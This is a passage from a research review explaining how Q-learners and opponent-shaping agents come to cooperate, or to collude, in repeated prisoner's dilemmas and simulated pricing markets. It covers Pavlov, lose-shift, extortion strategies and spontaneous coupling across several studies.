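The path to Pavlov depends on the values in the agents' table before training. Take the standard matrix with a discount factor of 0.6, a learning rate of 0.1 and no random exploration. Suppose the table starts with these values:

| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 4 | 5 |
| Both cooperated | 6 | 7 |

Defecting also has the higher value in the two remaining situations, so both agents begin by always defecting.

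As long as both agents defect, each earns 1 per round, and the only entry that changes is the value of defecting after mutual defection. It falls from 5 towards 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5. After 13 rounds it drops below the value of cooperating, which is still 4. Both agents now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, a policy Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift.

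The agents then alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 7 towards (1 + 0.6 × 3) / (1 − 0.6²) = 4.375. After eight more rounds it drops below 6, so the agents start to cooperate after mutual cooperation too. This makes them Pavlov players. From then on they earn 3 a round, and the value of continuing to cooperate rises from 6 towards 3 / (1 − 0.6) = 7.5.

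Bertrand and colleagues' theorem for agents that never explore covers every table that starts from constant defection and meets three conditions. With these payoffs and this discount factor, they are:

- The value of cooperating after mutual defection starts between 2.5 and 4.375.
- The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation starts between 4.375 and 7.5.
- The value of defecting after mutual defection starts below the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation.

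If the first value were below 2.5, the agents would never stop defecting. If the second were below 4.375, they would stay in the lose-shift cycle. If the second value were above 7.5, the value of cooperating would fall once they tried it, and they could go back to defecting.

These conditions are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary. When the starting values are hard to set by hand, as in a neural network, Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training against a partner that acts at random. In the example, that would give a value of 6.25 for defecting and 5.25 for cooperating in every situation. The value for cooperating is above the 4.375 limit in the first condition, but the same updates still lead from these starting values to Pavlov.

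The agents on this path start cooperating because the value of defecting has fallen below an optimistic estimate for an action they have not tried. A partner's punishment for defecting matters only later, when it makes leaving Pavlov unprofitable.

When the agents also explore, the theorem guarantees only that they reach "Pavlov or lose-shift" with high probability, provided the learning and exploration rates are small enough. Bertrand and colleagues count both strategies as cooperative, but two lose-shift players earn 3 and 1 in alternate rounds, which is no better on average than random play.

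Their simulations agree with the theory. They ran 100 trials of 2,000 rounds for each combination of learning and exploration rates, and agents cooperated more often when both rates were small. No run ended in cooperation at an exploration rate of 0.2. However, cooperation was easy to sustain in this game, which had payoffs of 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Pavlov needs a discount factor of only 0.125 to sustain cooperation with these payoffs, and the agents had a discount factor of 0.6.

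### One value table or two

A more serious limitation of the theorem is that both players use the same Q-table. In the example, they therefore switch to cooperation in the same round, and each immediately earns 3. Two agents with separate tables would probably switch at different times. The first to try cooperating would earn 0, which would lower its estimate of the value of cooperating. The shared table thus coordinates the players much as a hidden signal would. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof currently depends on sharing the table.

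Their experiment with deep Q-learning has the same limitation, because a single network again plays against itself. They first trained the network against a random partner, then let it play its copy while exploration fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. It moved from constant defection to Pavlov after about 6,000 training iterations. The five runs they show are evidence that a neural network can follow a similar path, but they provide little evidence of how often two separate networks would.

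In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) gave each agent its own table of action values and trained the agents with Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Q-learning values the next state by the action with the highest estimated value, while Expected SARSA averages over the actions the agent might choose, including exploratory ones.

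In one of their two games, a lone defector gets 1.5, each agent gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and a lone cooperator gets −0.2. Pavlov needs a discount factor of 1/2 in this game too if the agents hardly explore. Exploration raises this threshold, because agents that often make random moves benefit less from returning to cooperation. By Barfuss and Meylahn's formula, it rises to about 0.6 when agents choose at random in 10 percent of rounds. Their learners had much higher discount factors, 0.98 or 0.99.

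To test whether such learners would reach Pavlov, Barfuss and Meylahn first removed chance from the updates. Each agent learned from the exact average result of every action, given its partner's current policy, so only the starting values were random. At most 40 to 50 percent of 250 random starting points led to Pavlov, and only when the learning and exploration rates were below about 0.1. When the agents instead switched to the best reply to each other's last policy, at most 1.6 percent of the possible starting pairs of strategies led to Pavlov.

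They then put the noise back and had agents hold their policies fixed for a few thousand rounds before updating them from that sample. Agents learned Pavlov in more than 80 percent of 1,000 runs, about twice the share without noise. Learners that updated after every round also ended up cooperating almost all the time, but they needed around a million rounds, ten times as many as the batch learners.

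Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that noise helps because it dislodges agents from constant defection and grim trigger more easily than from Pavlov. Consistent with this, the share of runs in Pavlov kept rising over time, while the shares in the other two strategies rose at first and then fell. They did not prove this explanation, and they leave a formal treatment of the noise to later work.

This may explain the older negative results, since Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that Sandholm and Crites used too few rounds and too little exploration to see much cooperation between learners. It also means that learners don't need a shared table to cooperate, at least if they are very patient and never stop exploring. Such learners may not settle permanently on one strategy, though. Bertrand and colleagues describe the learners in this setting as moving between several strategies while playing Pavlov most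 of the time.

### Q-learners and people in the same games

*Algorithmic Cooperation*, by the economists Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), is the broadest test of how Q-learners behave across different payoffs and discount factors, and it also compares them with people. It uses a dilemma in which a lone defector earns 50, a lone cooperator earns 12, and each player earns 25 if both defect. Its twelve treatments combine three rewards for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors.

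For each treatment, the researchers trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners. Each agent had its own Q-table, remembered one round, and used settings from Calvano and colleagues' pricing study. Exploration started at 100 percent and shrank towards zero. Training stopped once neither agent had changed its policy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The researchers then froze the policies and measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds.

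The human data came from laboratory experiments in which the discount factor was the chance that a game continued after each round. Data for eight treatments came from earlier experiments, and Kasberger and colleagues recruited 240 participants for the other four. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the percentage of Q-learners' moves that were cooperative, and the second is the same percentage for people.

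| Discount factor | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 19 | 0 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| 0.90 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more than the Q-learners in every treatment, and significantly more in eight of the twelve, even though the human averages include early games when people were still learning and the Q-learners had finished training. The largest gap was at a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, where people cooperated 60 percent of the time and Q-learners almost never did. Both Pavlov and grim trigger can sustain cooperation in that treatment, so the existence of a cooperative equilibrium was not enough for the Q-learners to learn to cooperate.

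The 41-point gap at a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.9 was not statistically significant. That treatment had only six independent groups of people, and the learners' results had a standard deviation of 45 points. This is close to the maximum possible for their average, so most runs must have ended near full cooperation or full defection.

Even the Q-learners' best cooperation rate, 66 percent, is not far above the 50 percent that random moves would give. The strategies they learned explain why. At a reward of 48 and a discount factor of 0.95, 64 percent of agents learned lose-shift, which Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift. Only 10 percent learned Pavlov, 7 percent always cooperated, 6 percent played tit-for-tat and 3 percent always defected. At a discount factor of 0.9, 56 percent learned lose-shift, which helps explain why cooperation was higher there even though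 the agents were less patient.

Lose-shift is a poor strategy against itself. After mutual defection, the partner will cooperate next, and an agent that defects then earns 50 instead of 48. Two rounds later the pair is back at mutual defection whether or not the agent deviates, so deviating gives a higher return at any discount factor. A learner that keeps playing lose-shift against such a partner has therefore missed an easy improvement.

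Kasberger and colleagues explain why it appears much as Bertrand and colleagues explain the first step towards Pavlov. After mutual defection, the value of defecting again falls below the value of cooperating. If both agents switch to cooperating at about the same time, the high payoff reinforces the change. The agents then stop exploring before they discover anything better.

The starting values mattered less than Bertrand and colleagues' theorem might suggest. In Kasberger and colleagues' main set-up, agents began with very low values, close to those of an agent that expects to earn 6 in every round, but they still learned lose-shift and Pavlov. Five other ways of setting the starting values produced much the same range of strategies. A likely reason is that the agents acted almost entirely at random at first, so they had time to replace the starting values with ones learned from experience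 before settling on a policy.

People used different strategies from Q-learners to cooperate. In the four treatments with the higher rewards and discount factors, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and close variants accounted for 83 to 95 percent of the strategies that Kasberger and colleagues estimated from people's moves. People never played Pavlov or lose-shift in those treatments, while Q-learners almost never learned grim trigger when they kept the same partner.

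### More exploration and longer memory

Kasberger and colleagues also varied how much the agents explored. In the main experiments, exploration alone would have led an agent to try each entry in its table about 20 times. Raising that number to 1,000 increased cooperation in some games and reduced it in others. With a discount factor of 0.95, cooperation rose from 55 to 85 percent at a reward of 40, and from 60 to 91 percent at a reward of 48. In both cases, the Q-learners then cooperated slightly more than people did. Across the more favourable treatments, Pavlov replaced lose-shift as the most common strategy.

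At a reward of 32 and the same discount factor, more exploration cut cooperation from 38 to 8 percent, and 92 percent of agents learned to always defect. By the condition derived above, Pavlov is not an equilibrium of this game, because it would need a discount factor above (50 − 32) / (32 − 25), or about 2.6, which is impossible. Kasberger and colleagues regard it as an equilibrium, which is why they find the result notable. Grim trigger could have sustained cooperation, since its threshold is 0.72, but the agents didn't learn it. Much of the cooperation in the runs with less exploration therefore probably came from incomplete learning.

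Stability doesn't fully explain whether learners cooperate. At a reward of 40, Pavlov is an equilibrium when the discount factor is 0.9, well above the threshold of 0.67. More exploration still halved cooperation there, from 39 to about 20 percent. Whether learners find Pavlov seems to depend on how easily they can reach it as well as on whether it is stable. An agent that cooperates alone loses much more here than in Barfuss and Meylahn's game, relative to what the agents gain from mutual cooperation. That may make the first attempts at cooperation harder to sustain, though neither set of experiments isolates this cause.

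The effect of a longer memory also depended on how much the agents explored. With the original amount of exploration, a reward of 48 and a discount factor of 0.95, cooperation fell from 60 percent with one round of memory to 49 percent with two and 46 percent with three. With the larger amount, agents that remembered two rounds cooperated in 97 to 100 percent of rounds in the three treatments most favourable to cooperation, but in only 17 percent with a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.9.

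These near-perfect scores are the clearest sign in the study that independent learners with separate tables can cooperate. Testing only one configuration can be misleading, though, because Q-learners hardly do better than chance with the original settings but nearly always cooperate when they are patient and thorough and the reward is generous.

### Learning with partners or strangers

The people in these experiments met a new partner in each game, while the Q-learners trained with the same partner throughout. Kasberger and colleagues therefore tried two other ways of matching the learners. In both, the learners had one round of memory and the original amount of exploration.

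They first kept the pairs together but split training into separate games of random length, each starting fresh. Cooperation rates hardly changed, and agents still relied mostly on lose-shift and Pavlov.

The researchers then placed the learners in groups of ten and gave each one a random new partner from the group after each game. Cooperation stayed below 10 percent in every treatment except the two with a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 40 or 48. Lose-shift and Pavlov disappeared, and grim trigger became the main strategy among the agents that still cooperated.

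Lose-shift works only if the partner switches back and forth in step. Two agents that learn together can fall into this pattern, but an agent that keeps meeting new partners has less chance to do so. The result also fits Arslan and colleagues' simulated markets, where sellers that kept the same partner reached higher prices. Kasberger and colleagues caution that groups of ten also took longer to train, because all ten agents had to settle before training could stop. This may account for part of the fall in cooperation.

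## Do agents that adapt to each other's learning cooperate?

A Q-learner treats its partner as part of the environment, even though the partner's policy changes in response to what the Q-learner does. For example, an agent that always defects may teach its partner to defect too. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its behavior partly for its effect on what the other agent learns. An agent that ignores this effect is called a naive learner. "Opponent" is the usual term even when the two agents could cooperate.

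### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method called LOLA. A naive learner adjusts its policy parameters θ₁ to raise its expected return V₁, holding the partner's parameters θ₂ fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the return it will get after the partner has taken one naive learning step. Its update is

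θ₁ ← θ₁ + α · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + α · η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

where α is the agent's own step size and η is the partner's assumed learning rate. Without the last term, this is ordinary learning. The last term multiplies what the agent gains from a change in the partner's policy by the agent's influence on the direction of that change.

Take the standard matrix with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose agent A cooperates with probability x after its partner B has cooperated, and never after B has defected. B cooperates with probability y in every round. In the long run A cooperates in a share xy of rounds, so the average payoffs are

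V_A = 1 + 3y − xy and V_B = 1 − y + 3xy.

Let x and y both be 0.5. If A is naive, it lowers x, because the slope of its payoff with y fixed is −y = −0.5. The slope of B's payoff is 3x − 1, so B learns to defect once x falls below 1/3. LOLA's extra term accounts for the effect of x on B's learning. A's payoff rises by 3 − x = 2.5 per unit of y, and B's slope rises by 3 per unit of x, so the extra term is 2.5 × 3 × η = 7.5η. With η = 0.1, A's total slope is −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25, so A raises x instead.

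A LOLA agent needs its partner's parameters, payoff function and learning rule to calculate the extra term. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the parameters from the partner's observed actions, but it still needs the payoff function and learning rule. LOLA is therefore a borderline case of cooperation without a shared reward. The agent optimizes only its own return, but its update uses the partner's payoffs to predict what the partner will learn.

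Over 50 runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged a reward of −1.06 per round, which corresponds to a cooperation index of 0.94. The index for naive learners was 0.02. Most LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. When they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, their index was 0.83.

Foerster and colleagues also used the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60 percent when they had to estimate their partner's parameters.

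LOLA's assumptions are also inconsistent. *COLA* (2022) points out that each agent assumes its partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. It is therefore not obvious why they cooperate.

### Extortion in numbers

The explanation starts with how a shaper affects a partner that really is naive. In the example above, A can choose x and let B learn. The table shows their average payoffs if B always cooperates.

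| A's chance of cooperating after B cooperates | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

B can always get 1 by defecting. At x = 0.3 it therefore does better to defect, but at 0.4 or 0.5 it does better to cooperate if it is patient enough. At 0.5, cooperating lowers B's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 1.5 on average in the next round, so B does better to cooperate only if its discount factor is above 2/3.

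This is extortion because A's policy makes cooperation B's best reply, but A keeps most of the gains. At x = 0.5, A gains 2.5 over mutual defection and B gains 0.5, a ratio of five to one. The ratio is the same whatever B does, because A cooperates half as often as B in the long run. William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of strategies with this property in 2012. A lower x gives A a larger share but gives B less reason to cooperate, so B learns more slowly.

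### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that cooperation between shapers develops from extortion. They first used exact gradients to train learning-aware agents against naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned policies that closely resembled Press and Dyson's extortion strategies, even when they started from constant defection.

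When two of these agents played each other, they moved from extortion to cooperation. The example shows why this can happen. If both agents use x = 0.5, they soon end up defecting, since neither cooperates after a defection. But an extra cooperative act lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and, on average, prompts half a cooperative act from its partner, which adds 1.5. Each agent can therefore raise its own payoff by cooperating more.

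This pressure alone doesn't make cooperation stable, because it also favours cooperating after the partner defects, and an agent that cooperates unconditionally gives its partner a reason to defect. Naive learners create the opposing pressure, because an agent can extort them only if its cooperation depends on theirs. In a mixed population, agents therefore have reason both to keep their cooperation conditional and to be generous.

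In an experiment with 32 seeds, Meulemans and colleagues found that mixed populations of naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, while populations of only learning-aware agents kept defecting. Constant defection is an equilibrium of the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not of training in the mixed population, because an agent gains by rewarding naive partners that cooperate. Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium there either, since a slightly different policy teaches naive partners faster. Agents that started from tit-for-tat moved away from it but still cooperated fully with each other.

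The same account explains when LOLA agents cooperate. A LOLA agent shapes a simulated naive learner that starts from the real partner's current parameters. If the simulation runs for only a few learning steps, the simulated learner stays close to the real partner and the LOLA agent has both incentives, but over many steps the two diverge and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead and failed to when they looked far ahead. An agent trained with 20 steps of lookahead extorted a new naive learner that was trained against it.

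### Shaping without higher derivatives

LOLA's update requires a model of how the partner learns and a second derivative that is hard to estimate from sampled games. Meulemans and colleagues avoid both problems with COALA-PG, a method that lets the partner actually learn during training and measures the result.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a naive partner plays 20 batches of 16 parallel games, each ten rounds long, and updates its policy between batches. The learning-aware agent keeps its parameters fixed, but its actions can depend on everything it has seen so far in its sequence of 20 games, one from each batch. Its objective is its total payoff over that sequence. The partner's learning is therefore part of the environment, so an ordinary policy gradient is enough to train the agent.

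The main difficulty is assigning credit to each action for its effects. An action directly affects the rest of its own game, and it also has a small effect on every later game in all 16 parallel sequences through the partner's next update. COALA-PG weights both effects correctly. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives the current game 16 times too much weight relative to later ones, which obscures the benefit of shaping the partner's learning.

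COALA-PG agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other when 75 percent of their training partners were naive. Agents trained with the M-FOS update in the same population defected. COALA-PG agents also defected when Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners. These results come from five seeds that were not used to choose the settings.

### Learning within a single game

COALA-PG still needs a designer to make some agents naive and others learning-aware. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one kind of agent could play both roles. Its agents are sequence models, neural networks whose next action can depend on the whole history of a game. They can adapt to a partner during a game without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Other agents can extort an agent that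 adapts this way, just as they can extort a naive learner. Training changes the agent's parameters between games and can teach it to extort others.

Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy depended only on the previous round, and its five probabilities of cooperating were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Games lasted 100 rounds, and the agents weren't told what kind of partner they had. The payoffs were 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator, so a pair's average payoff is also its cooperation index.

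Weis and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. One, the standard method A2C, adjusts a policy directly from the agent's own payoffs. The other, which they call Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), uses a network that predicts the agent's own actions, observations and payoffs. The network first trains on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. The agent then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and shifts its choices towards actions that do better in the simulations. The network trains on the resulting games, and this cycle of play and training repeats 30 times.

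Agents trained with either algorithm learned to cooperate with other learners, and the reported results average ten seeds. Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways, and in each case the agents ended up defecting:

- **No varied partners.** The agents trained only against another learner. For PPI, this test also replaced the initial training data with games of purely random moves, so it changed two things at once. The A2C version has no such initial training, so it is the cleaner test.
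- **Partner identity revealed.** Each agent received the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy, or a signal that its partner was another learner. An agent with this information doesn't need to work out who its partner is. It can also learn a separate policy for other learners, which puts it in much the same position as an agent that never meets anyone else.

### Isolating the mechanism

These tests show that the conditions matter, but not that extortion is the reason. Weis and colleagues therefore reproduced the proposed steps one at a time with PPI agents, again using ten seeds.

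The researchers first trained agents only against random fixed strategies. During a game, these agents identified the strategy they faced and moved towards the best reply to it. The researchers then froze these agents and trained new ones against them. The new agents learned to extort the frozen ones, inducing them to cooperate while taking a larger share of the payoff. Finally, the researchers trained two extorters against each other. Each drew more cooperation from the other within a game, and training reinforced the change until both largely cooperated.

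The A2C results were less stable than the PPI results. A2C extorters earned about 1.25 per round against their frozen partners, compared with about 0.9 for PPI extorters. When two A2C extorters trained together, they first moved towards cooperation, but with some seeds they later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The last step of the mechanism is therefore well supported for PPI but only partly supported for A2C, the standard algorithm, although A2C agents did cooperate in the full mixed population.

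### What the designer supplied

Every agent in the study optimises only its own payoff, and the A2C agents fit the definition of an independent learner. But the agents' cooperation still depends on the designer's choices about which partners they meet, how often, and what they know about them. For PPI, the designer also chose the initial training data.

The randomly drawn fixed strategies don't reward cooperation much in themselves. In this game, an agent's payoff falls by 1 when it cooperates and rises by 2 when its partner does. Counting only the next round, an agent therefore gains by cooperating only if that raises the partner's probability of cooperating by more than 0.5. With probabilities drawn uniformly at random, this happens one time in eight. These partners mainly give the agents a reason to find out who they are facing, so the designer didn't simply train the agents to be cooperative.

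Varying an agent's partners doesn't always produce cooperation. Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners cooperated less when they kept changing partners within a group of ten. But they remembered only one round and met only other learners, whereas Weis and colleagues' agents remember the whole game and often meet partners that don't learn.

The fixed length of the games is another reason for doubt, because perfectly optimising agents would not cooperate if they knew which round was the last. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. This is reasonable for these networks, but larger ones might learn to count the rounds and stop cooperating near the end.

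With ten seeds, the true failure rate could also be as high as 26 percent, even if every run ended in cooperation. For A2C, the researchers chose the best-performing training settings for each experiment, which would bias the results towards success if they compared settings on the same seeds they reported.

### Unfamiliar learners

In both studies, the cooperating agents had trained in the same population, which is weaker evidence than cooperation with a learner they had not trained with. Meulemans and colleagues trained COALA-PG agents together with M-FOS agents, and both kinds earned about 0.85 on a scale where mutual cooperation earns 1, but they had adapted to each other during training.

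In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt COALA-PG, which has no public code, and reproduced its extortion of naive learners. They could not reproduce its cooperation in a mixed population, where their version scored 0.035 against a pass mark of 0.5. Their reconstruction may be at fault, but this leaves a central result without an independent replication.

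They also held a tournament of nine learning methods in a prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 5. Mutual cooperation earns 3 per round and random play earns 2.25. Both agents averaged more than random play in only three of the 36 pairings between different methods, and all three included a version of LOLA that is given both agents' payoffs. The COALA-PG entrant had trained only against naive learners, so the tournament doesn't test its mixed-population version. The averages cover the whole learning period, so they may understate how much the agents cooperated by the end. Even so, most of these shapers did not get one another to cooperate.

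The winner was Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, which learns a rule for updating a policy. When used, the rule needs only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. By the end of 50 matches, naive partners cooperated in 93 percent of rounds, while DUOS agents cooperated in 16 percent. When the researchers replayed the matches with the DUOS agents using their final policy from the start, the naive partners cooperated in 14 percent of rounds. The partners' cooperation therefore depended on how the DUOS agents' policy changed during the matches, not just on the final policy.

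DUOS agents also cooperated with each other almost completely by the end, even when their rules came from different training runs. Although the finished agents don't use a shared reward, they were trained with one, since each copy received credit for the average of both copies' payoffs whenever two of them met. The result is therefore weaker evidence of cooperation with strangers than it appears.

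The clearest success with an unfamiliar learner has a similar problem, because only one of the two agents is a plain self-interested learner. Morri and colleagues' agent switches between a cooperative and a hostile policy, and it adds an estimate of its partner's value to its own. They paired it with a standard learner that defects when it trains with a copy of itself. The pair's joint payoff reached 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two standard learners.

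### Larger games

Weis and colleagues tested agents only in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. They suggest that foundation models, which also adapt in context and train on varied data, might come to cooperate in the same way, but the networks they tested were small.

Meulemans and colleagues went somewhat further by testing agents in CleanUp-lite, a two-player game on a small grid. Agents earn payoffs by picking apples, which grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river. They can also "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for five steps. COALA-PG agents from a mixed population earned more with each other, shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped less than agents trained with earlier methods that also avoid modelling the partner's updates. The naive learners would have learned too slowly from scratch, so they started as copies of the learning-aware agents.

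Lee and colleagues had less success in the Coin Game, where DUOS learned a rule almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning, with no sign of shaping. They suspect that the form of the rule was too restrictive for this game.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a method for more than two players. It makes an agent that has done better than expected so far favour actions that benefit the others, and one that has done worse favour actions that hurt them. Because the update includes how much the others gain from each action, the method, like LOLA, requires the other agents' payoffs or estimates of them, which an independent learner doesn't have.

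## Can payoffs rise above Nash because the agents failed to learn?

Agents with no memory of past moves can't reward or punish each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent's Q-table has only two entries, one for each action. If two such agents still average more than 1 per round in the standard matrix, something other than reward and punishment must explain the high payoffs.

Researchers have repeatedly found memoryless learners that earn more than the Nash payoff. The usual explanation is that the learners' value estimates are wrong, and the way they learn keeps them from collecting the experience that would correct those estimates.

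### Spontaneous coupling

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how wrong value estimates can sustain cooperation. Its agents are memoryless Q-learners that never stop exploring. Each agent updates only the value of the action it has just taken, so its estimate for an action it rarely takes stays out of date.

In the standard matrix, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0, each update moves a value a tenth of the way towards the payoff just received. If both agents value cooperating at 2.90 and defecting at 2.80, they both cooperate until agent A explores and defects once.

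| Round | Moves of A and B | Payoffs | A's values for C and D afterwards | B's values for C and D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | 4, 0 | 2.90, 2.92 | 2.61, 2.80 |
| 2 | D, D | 1, 1 | 2.90, 2.73 | 2.61, 2.62 |
| 3 | C, D | 0, 4 | 2.61, 2.73 | 2.61, 2.76 |
| 4 | D, D | 1, 1 | 2.61, 2.56 | 2.61, 2.58 |
| 5 | C, C | 3, 3 | 2.65, 2.56 | 2.65, 2.58 |

The first round makes defecting look better to A and cooperating look worse to B, so both defect in the second. Joint defection gives each agent only 1, which lowers their value for defecting. A goes back to cooperating one round before B, gets 0, and ends up with the same value for cooperating as B. After one more joint defection, they return to cooperation together.

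Cooperating with a defector earns 0, but each agent has done so only once, so it still values cooperating at 2.61 after the fourth round. From the fifth round, joint cooperation pushes that value back up towards 3. The agents keep cooperating until exploration makes defecting look better again, and the cycle repeats.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the agents' estimates spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but each payoff depends on both moves, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together. The agents in the example give no weight to the future, so a threat could not have influenced them.

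To analyse the cycle, Banchio and Mantegazza replaced the random updates with their average effect in continuous time. They proved that agents with identical starting values can remain in a mostly cooperative state if their exploration rate is below a limit that depends on the payoffs. The standard matrix is a rescaled version of one of their games, and its limit is 1 − √(1/3), or about 0.42. This is far above the rates of 0.1 or less that researchers usually choose. At a rate of 0.1, their formula implies that both agents prefer cooperating about 97 percent of the time. Neither the 0.42 limit nor the 97 percent figure depends on the discount factor.

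Some starting values lead to constant defection instead, even below the limit. When the two agents start with different values, the equations become chaotic and the proof no longer applies, although simulations show similar cycles.

Coupling also appeared in a simulated advertising market, where two advertisers chose which of three keywords to bid on. Bidding on all three was the best choice whatever the other advertiser did. But in 18 of 50 simulations, each advertiser learned not to bid on the other's brand name, which raised each one's expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

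Banchio and Mantegazza regard coupling as a form of collusion. Each agent cooperates only as long as it underestimates what it would earn by defecting, so coupling does not meet the earlier definition of implicit cooperation.

A learner without memory still reacts to its partner through its changing value estimates, so the boundary is less clear than this suggests. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, proved that a memoryless Q-learner that never explores will eventually defect for good against one that keeps exploring. The exploring agent then earns less than the Nash payoff. Conjeaud compares this to tit-for-tat because the learner can cooperate but stops when its partner takes advantage of it, although unlike tit-for-tat, it never resumes cooperating.

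### Genuine and spurious collusion

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call high prices genuine collusion if sellers maintain them because they expect rivals to retaliate against a price cut. They call the collusion spurious if the sellers are just missing a chance to earn more. They study how the sellers' method of exploration affects which kind emerges.

The sellers can explore by choosing actions at random, gradually doing so less often. Alternatively, they can use optimistic initialisation, which sets every action's starting value above anything the agent could earn. Each action the agent tries then earns less than its value, so the agent lowers that value and tries another. The agent explores without random moves, but stops once one action's value settles above the rest.

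This can happen too early. Suppose two agents in the standard matrix have defected together until the value of defecting is 2.9, while cooperating still has an optimistic value of 3.5. Both now cooperate, and the value of cooperating falls towards 3 but never below 2.9, so neither agent defects again or discovers that defecting would now earn 4.

Calvano and colleagues compared the two methods in a market where two sellers offered the same product. Each unit cost 1, buyers would pay at most 2, and sellers chose from 15 prices. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations per setting. Memoryless sellers that explored at random almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With optimistic starting values, they settled well above cost.

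The researchers then let the sellers remember the last round's prices. Optimistic sellers still charged high prices when the discount factor was close to zero, even though sellers that hardly value the future have no reason to fear retaliation. Sellers that explored at random priced competitively when they were impatient, but earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit when they were patient enough. Calvano and colleagues conclude that sellers that explore at random can genuinely collude, and that optimistic initialisation probably caused the high prices among memoryless or impatient sellers.

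### Learning about actions not taken

The stale values arise because the learner updates only the value of the action it just took. A synchronous learner updates the value of every action after each round, using what each would have earned against the partner's actual move.

In the standard matrix, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating would have against the same move. After each synchronous update, the gap between the two values is therefore

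new gap = (1 − α) × old gap + α × 1.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and the starting values from the coupling example, the gap starts at −0.10. After one round it is 0.01, so the agent defects. The gap then rises towards 1 whatever the partner does. The discount factor makes no difference for memoryless agents, because the future term is the same for both actions. Banchio and Mantegazza proved more generally that in any game with a dominant strategy, memoryless agents that learn about every action at the same speed learn to play that strategy if all players keep exploring.

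*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) shows that a failure to learn can keep prices far above Nash. Its sellers had no memory, a discount factor of zero and optimistic starting values. Each unit cost 2, the monopoly price was 10, and the two Nash prices were about 2.03 and 2.13. When sellers updated only their value estimate for the price they had charged, the median final price over 100 runs was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. When they updated the estimates for all prices, every run ended at 2.13 after about 105 rounds.

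Exact counterfactuals require sellers to know demand and see the rival's price. Asker and colleagues therefore also tried sellers that knew only that a higher price never sells more. This knowledge lowered the median to 2.13, although one run ended at 3.84.

The two groups of economists differ over how well random exploration corrects the estimates. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023), sellers explored at random for twice as long as the original sellers took to settle, but this had only limited success in lowering prices. The results don't directly contradict each other, because Asker and colleagues added random exploration to optimistic starting values, while Calvano and colleagues compared the two separately. When Calvano and colleagues mixed them, prices moved closer to cost as the share of random exploration grew.

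### Agents that only average their payoffs

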